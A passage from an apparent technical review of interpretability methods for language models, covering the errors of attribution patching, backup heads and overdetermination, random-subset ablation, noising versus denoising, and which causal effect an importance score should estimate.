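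There is little evidence on whether AtP\* or the HVP correction finds more real false negatives. Zhang and Wang included AtP\* only in their smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, using their own implementation. The error for heads fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with AtP\* and to 1.0% with one HVP step. For neuron inputs, it fell from 35.2% to 33.8% with AtP\* and to 11.7% with one HVP step. But they describe GradDrop, which is part of AtP\*, as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes under perturbation". Kramár and colleagues' version blocks each layer in turn regardless of the perturbation, so Zhang and Wang seem to have tested a different method from the original AtP\*.

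Zhang and Wang criticize AtP\* for using only local curvature. That description doesn't fit GradDrop, and it is also imprecise for the attention fix, which acts locally but recomputes the attention weights exactly instead of estimating them from a second derivative.

### Learning the errors from real patches

Real patches can also correct the scores of unpatched components if the errors are similar across components or prompts. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses this idea. It has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts of the same task.

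On a single prompt, Guided-AP uses 256 real patches per layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their gradient scores, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches eight random neurons from each. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest gradient scores. It then applies the median error of the 64 randomly chosen neurons as a correction for every neuron that remains unpatched.

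In Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with patching only the largest scores for the same running time. On name completion it brought the total error below 1% of the summed effects in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for ordinary verification. The random sample is essential, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

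None of this helps much with a cancelled score. Every unpatched neuron receives the same correction, so a neuron with a gradient score of 0.01 and a true effect of 0.10 still ranks among thousands whose true effects are close to zero. Guided-AP would find it only if the random sample included it, and the chance of that is 1 in 224 when sampling 64 of 14,336 neurons.

The version for many prompts looks more promising because it learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 real patches of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average gradient score on new prompts. If cancellation made a head's score 0.09 too low on every prompt, this correction would add the 0.09 back. On factual completion, it reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in both models they tested.

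However, Guided-AP can learn a head's error only after patching that head, and it patches the heads with the largest gradient scores. It makes 32 patches per prompt among the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, so it never patches a head whose score stays near zero on every prompt because of cancellation. Only 10% to 28% of heads received any correction, depending on the model and task.

Guided-AP's correction can be even worse for a head whose cancellation varies between prompts. Suppose the head's true effect is always 0.10, but its gradient score is 0.01 on half the prompts and 0.19 on the other half. The average score of 0.10 is correct. If Guided-AP patches the head only where it scores 0.19, it measures an overestimate of 0.09 and subtracts this from the average, which creates a false negative with a score of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias of this kind may explain their worst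 result, a 52% increase in error on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B. Patching randomly chosen heads on the calibration prompts would avoid the bias but leave fewer patches for the heads that matter most.

They also tested a variant, ProbeCal, that learns from curvature instead of real patches. To isolate each head's curvature without computing a separate Hessian-vector product (HVP) for each head, ProbeCal multiplies each head's patch by a random sign, computes one HVP for all heads together, and multiplies each head's result by the same sign again. A head's own curvature is unaffected because its sign appears twice, while its interactions with other heads average out over many random draws.

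ProbeCal covers every head, including those with scores near zero, so in principle it suits cancellation better than Guided-AP. It reduced the error of the average effects on factual completion by 46%, less than Guided-AP did, but it slightly improved the Qwen2.5 name-completion averages that Guided-AP had made worse. It also misses distant bends, and on one task its 400 products took 52 seconds, while 1,600 real patches took 14 seconds. Neither method has been shown to recover more of the ten most important heads when it corrects average effects, which would test for false negatives more directly.

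## Backups, joint ablation and what counts as importance

Suppose two components each output 1 on the clean run, and the metric is $y = \min(1, a + b)$, so either one is enough. Ablating one component or changing it slightly leaves $y$ at 1, so its total effect and gradient score are both zero. Ablating both lowers $y$ to 0. The interaction term is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which here is $1 - (0 + 0) = 1$.

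The gradient score of zero is correct in this case, because ablating one component alone has no effect. A second-order correction, a multi-step correction and a real patch would also return zero. To find the pair, a researcher has to measure or estimate the effect of ablating both components together.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory, event E causally depends on event C if E would happen with C but not without it. Ablation tests for this kind of dependence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes two standard counterexamples to this theory and applies them to neural networks. In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither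 throw. This is called overdetermination, and the pair above is another example.

In the second case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup. That holds only if the backup is imperfect, because ablating the primary component changes nothing when the backup fully compensates for it. In that case, as Gong and colleagues point out, researchers can underestimate both components.

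Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which grew out of work with Judea Pearl, handles these cases by testing dependence while holding other variables at chosen values. In its later version, the held variables must keep the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. When both rocks hit together, the later version treats the two throws jointly as the cause. An earlier version also allows some values that the variables did not actually have, so we can remove Billy's throw and find that whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy's.

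Both tests have counterparts in a neural network. Freezing a backup at its clean output holds it at its actual value, while ablating it along with the primary component sets it to a non-actual value. To compare the tests, suppose a primary component adds 1 and a backup adds 1 only if the primary is missing. In the corrupted run, no component adds anything.

| Test of one component | Either of an overdetermined pair | Primary with a backup | The backup |
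|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate it and hold the other at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate it after ablating the other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore it alone in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Freezing finds the primary component but misses an overdetermined pair. Restoring a component in the corrupted run (denoising) finds the pair but misses the backup, because the backup's clean output is zero and restoring it has no effect. Only the third test finds every component, but it requires knowing which other component to ablate.

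A component can pass the freezing test without being a backup. If it is a suppressor that weakens when the primary is removed, holding it at its clean value also makes the ablation more damaging. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair comes from suppressors of this kind. If so, preemption is the wrong description, because a suppressor already works against the answer on the clean run, while Billy's rock does nothing to the bottle when Suzy's hits it first.

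It is also unclear how common strict overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that parallel causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues studied in 2025 come close to strict overdetermination, because removing two of them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but they are scores within one head rather than separate components.

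Mueller's objection to accepting a few missed components in exchange for speed is that the misses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss those kinds.

### Ablating random subsets

Trying every combination of components is impossible in practice, since even 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Kramár and colleagues instead ablate random subsets, including each component independently with probability $p$. A component's score is the average effect of ablating the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of ablating those that don't. Each run gives information about every component and can use a different prompt pair, so averaging over many prompts takes little extra computation.

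They designed the method to estimate single effects, and it does so without bias if effects simply add up. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the effect of ablating a subset $S$ is

$$E(S) = \sum_{i\in S} C_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\sigma_{ij},$$

where $C_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the interaction term for a pair. Now compare the subsets that contain component $n$ with those that do not. The other components are equally likely to appear in both groups, so their own contributions and the interactions among them cancel in the subtraction. What remains is $C_n$, plus $\sigma_{nj}$ whenever another component $j$ is also in the subset, which happens with probability $p$. The expected score is therefore

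$$C_n + p\sum_{j\neq n}\sigma_{nj}.$$

For the overdetermined pair, $C_n$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, so each component scores $p$. A direct count gives the same answer, because a fraction $p$ of the subsets that contain $a$ also contain $b$ and have an effect of 1, while no subset without $a$ has any effect.

The pair thus shows up only as a small contribution to the scores, which someone estimating single effects would treat as bias. At $p = 0.01$, each component in the pair scores 0.01, the same as an unrelated component whose own effect is 0.01. Repeating the sampling at $p = 0.02$ would distinguish them, because the pair's scores would double and the other component's would not change. If three components could each do the job alone, each one's score would fall to $p^2$, or 0.0001 at $p = 0.01$, since the effect appears only when all three are in the subset. A larger $p$ strengthens the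 signal but also damages more of the model in each run.

The bias adds up all of a component's interactions, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel. The interaction term is positive when two components are redundant. It is negative when both have to work, because ablating either one already does all the damage. A component that is redundant with one partner and depends equally on another would show no bias.

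Kramár and colleagues also use subset sampling to check for false negatives after running AtP\*. They exclude the 1,024 components with the highest scores and ablate random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they test the hypothesis that its effect is at least as large as a given threshold. They can rule out a missed effect of that size only if they reject the hypothesis for every component. The lowest threshold at which they can do this is an upper limit on any missed effect, at a confidence level of 90%, 99% or 99.9%. In one example, the sampling identified the largest false negative fairly early. In another, with many prompts, there was no large false negative, and the limit kept falling as the sample grew.

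This limit applies to the effects of ablating components one at a time. A report that no remaining component has an effect above 0.05 would be correct for the overdetermined pair, even though ablating both together removes 1.

A third method in the same study ablates fixed blocks of components, then individually ablates the members of the blocks with the largest effects. If both components of the pair happened to be in one block, the first step would detect the pair, but the second would measure zero effect for each component.

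### Interactions inside a single patch

Ordinary patching already gives some information about redundancy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and co-authors, June 2026) subtracts a component's denoising effect from its noising effect, or contribution. The difference measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. For either member of the overdetermined pair, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so the difference is −1. If the model needed both components, the difference would be +1.

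The difference also has a simple relation to curvature. Let $\delta_M$ be the change that the corrupted prompt makes to the component's output, and $\delta_B$ the change it makes to everything that reaches the residual stream around the component. Then

$$\text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect} = \delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the metric's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the clean and corrupted states. It vanishes if the later network is linear. The second-order correction for a gradient score uses $\delta_M$ on both sides of the matrix, so it measures a different curvature and can't stand in for this one.

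Because both changes appear in the product, the choice of corrupted prompt matters a lot. In GPT-2 Small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15. A researcher who uses very similar prompts may therefore see little sign of interaction, even when a larger change would reveal a lot in the same model.

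The name-completion circuit shows that each ranking misses something.

| Heads in GPT-2 Small | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 12 | 1 |
| Four backup heads that behave like name movers | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| Nine heads that help detect the repeated name | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

Restoring head 9.9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.58, but ablating it alone lowers the difference by only 0.29. By contrast, restoring one of the nine detecting heads does almost nothing, because these heads are useful only in combination with other heads and the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name to detect.

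A low noising effect and a high denoising effect suggest that a head is redundant, but they don't show what it is redundant with. Three of the four backup heads in the table had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, with interaction terms of at most 0.02 in size. Presumably they overlap with some other part of the model. Head 10.2 behaved more like a true backup, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Its denoising effect was only about 0.12, as expected for a component that is mostly inactive on the clean run. Head 11.2 fits Ahmad and colleagues' description better, since its effect changed from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

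Interactions between heads can be large enough to reverse the effect of ablating a whole group. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, so no single importance score for these heads would predict both results.

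Some common test beds can't show these effects. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from a written program, so that the correct circuit is known. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that 99 of 129 such models show no measurable difference between noising and denoising for any component. A method could do very well on these models and still miss redundant components in a trained model.

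### OR gates in circuit discovery

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour, and redundancy makes the choice of circuit partly arbitrary. If two connections can each do the job, a search for the smallest working circuit is likely to drop one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe this with three kinds of gate. Any one input is enough at an OR gate, all inputs are necessary at an AND gate, and each input contributes separately at an ADDER gate.

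The usual search by noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, but its result for an OR gate depends on the method. A greedy search, which removes connections one at a time, removes the first input it tests because doing so has no effect, then keeps the second because the first is already gone. The order of the search therefore determines which input it keeps. A gradient method scores every connection on the intact model and finds neither input.

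Chen and colleagues therefore run each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the results:

- Connections that only the denoising search finds belong to OR gates.
- Connections that only the noising search finds belong to AND gates.
- Connections that both searches find belong to ADDER gates.

For a gradient method, this means taking a second gradient on the corrupted run. In the opening example, both components are 0 on that run, where the slope is 1, so each scores 1. A researcher can therefore detect an overdetermined pair with a gradient if they take it where the components are missing.

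In GPT-2 Small, the classification worked as intended on name completion. Removing one input of a supposed OR gate hardly changed the output distribution. For AND gates, removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one. OR gates almost always took their inputs from components with the same function, while AND gates combined different functions. Chen and colleagues also deleted whole circuits from the model. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for the gradient method.

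The classification depends on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, ordinary ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of connections, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee a correct match. The combined circuits also reproduced the model's normal behaviour no better than noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is so far mostly theoretical. The denoising search also can't find a backup that is inactive on the clean run.

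### Removing the primary component first

Gong and colleagues designed their method, conditional co-ablation, for silent backups. It starts from a primary set $S$ that the researcher already knows. For every other component $u$, it measures the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model and again after the removal of $S$:

$$\text{growth}(u) = V(\text{effect of } u \text{ without } S) - V(\text{effect of } u \text{ with } S).$$

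$V$ is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the clean probabilities of the tokens. A shift that affects all logits equally doesn't change $V$, and the researcher doesn't need to specify which token is correct. The measurement requires two ablation runs per candidate, plus two reference runs shared by all candidates.

Subtracting the first effect matters because a component important in both conditions is not a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three could distinguish them. They also show that the change in a component's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interaction terms between it and members of $S$, including those with three or more components. Two ablations are therefore enough to find the total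 without measuring each term.

They tested this on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Score | Model state | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.60 |
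| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.65 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.67 |
| Gradient score | Name movers removed | 0.77 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.76 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | Both | 0.94 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Both | 0.94 |

The growth in the AtP\* score did as well as the growth in real ablation effects. So gradient scores are weak on this task because they are computed only on the intact model, not because of the linear approximation.

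The result also depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Holding the normalisation at its clean scale raised the main result from 0.94 to 0.98, mostly by suppressing growth in heads that aren't backups.

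This is hard to reconcile fully with the three backup heads whose effects did not change in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. If three of the eight heads had not responded at all, a ranking by response would probably have done worse. But Gong and colleagues' metric counts any change in the next-token distribution, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* counts only the difference between two names. A head might respond to the loss of the name movers without affecting that difference.

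Other tests of the method gave weaker results. Ablating the eight top-ranked heads along with the name movers should have the same effect as ablating the documented backups along with them, but the resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart. With eight random heads in place of the top-ranked ones, the gap was 1.24. Across twelve cases with other primary sets, the growth scores agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method seems to recover the best-known example well but to be much less reliable as a general detector.

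It also needs a primary set to start from. Both components of the overdetermined pair have single scores of zero, so those scores would give no reason to pick either one. A researcher could instead start from components with a high denoising effect or a high direct effect.

A simpler version of the same idea is to remove the circuit a search finds and then repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, deleted the connections of each circuit it found and ran the same gradient-based search on what remained. It found no strong, compact backup circuit. This is mild evidence that the original circuits were not arbitrary choices among equally good alternatives, but, as the study acknowledges, it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many weak connections.

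### Which effect a score should estimate

The gradient corrections in the earlier sections all treat some quantity, usually the total effect, as the ground truth. McGrath and colleagues gave the main reason to doubt that choice. They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablating a layer removes what it writes and may also break later layers. In Chinchilla 7B, they found that the total effect was usually smaller. The total effect describes the model after it has adjusted to the ablation, so it can be a poor guide to how the intact model reached its answer.

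Kramár and colleagues reply that direct effects, though cheap to compute, are no substitute because they miss components that act only through others. The opening example supports this reply. A model could compute $\min(1, a+b)$ in two ways:

- A later component reads $a + b$ and writes the minimum to the output. Neither $a$ nor $b$ writes to the output itself, so both have a direct effect of 0.
- Both components write directly to the output, and a later suppressor subtracts anything above 1. Each then has a direct effect of 1.

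The two models respond identically to every ablation of $a$ and $b$. A direct effect therefore depends on where in the model the computation takes place, as well as on what the component is needed for. GradDrop also depends on that location, and would give each component $1/(L-1)$ in the second model and 0 in the first.

The reply is less convincing for a head that writes strongly to the output but has a small total effect because later heads compensate. Here actual causality suggests a middle course of holding the compensating components at their clean values and letting everything else respond. The measured effect then depends on which components are held. For example, holding the main responding heads in Pythia-2.8B nearly quadrupled the effect that Gupta and colleagues measured, and the results with and without holding them are both correct.

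Actual causality can also count too many components as causes. Suppose a component's effects along two paths are +1 and −1, so its total effect is zero. If we hold the component that carries the −1 effect at its clean value, the metric depends on the first component again, so Halpern's test would count the first component as a cause. GradDrop applies a gradient version of this test to each layer in turn. Whether such a component should get a higher score depends on whether the researcher wants to predict the result of removing it or to describe what it does on the clean run.

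When a component acts only through others, Mueller recommends measuring its effect on an intermediate activation as well as on the output. An earlier study had traced the circuit Pythia-70M uses to continue a numbered list. The circuit included a layer-3 feature (a direction in the activations with an interpretable meaning) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained where this feature came from. Mueller used the feature's activation as the metric and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Mueller also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the test prompts more than counting. But including every such local dependence would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

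Rushing and Nanda think the dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. Circuit analysis only requires deciding whether a component belongs in the circuit, not measuring its exact effect, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If repair offsets 70% of a head's effect of 1.0, the head still scores 0.3, far above a typical head. They allow for two exceptions. Repair can be complete or excessive on some narrow sets of prompts, and components near the cut-off can be misclassified if some undergo more repair than others.

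The name-completion results partly support them. Head 9.9's effect was nearly 90% smaller under noising than under denoising, yet it still ranked 12th, well inside a circuit of 26 heads. One of the backups fell to 128th out of 144, too low for any reasonable cut-off to include it. The first exception may also be broader than it sounds. Rushing and Nanda's evidence that repair is incomplete comes from general text, but researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks such as name completion, where Gupta and colleagues found complete repair in the three smaller Pythia models.
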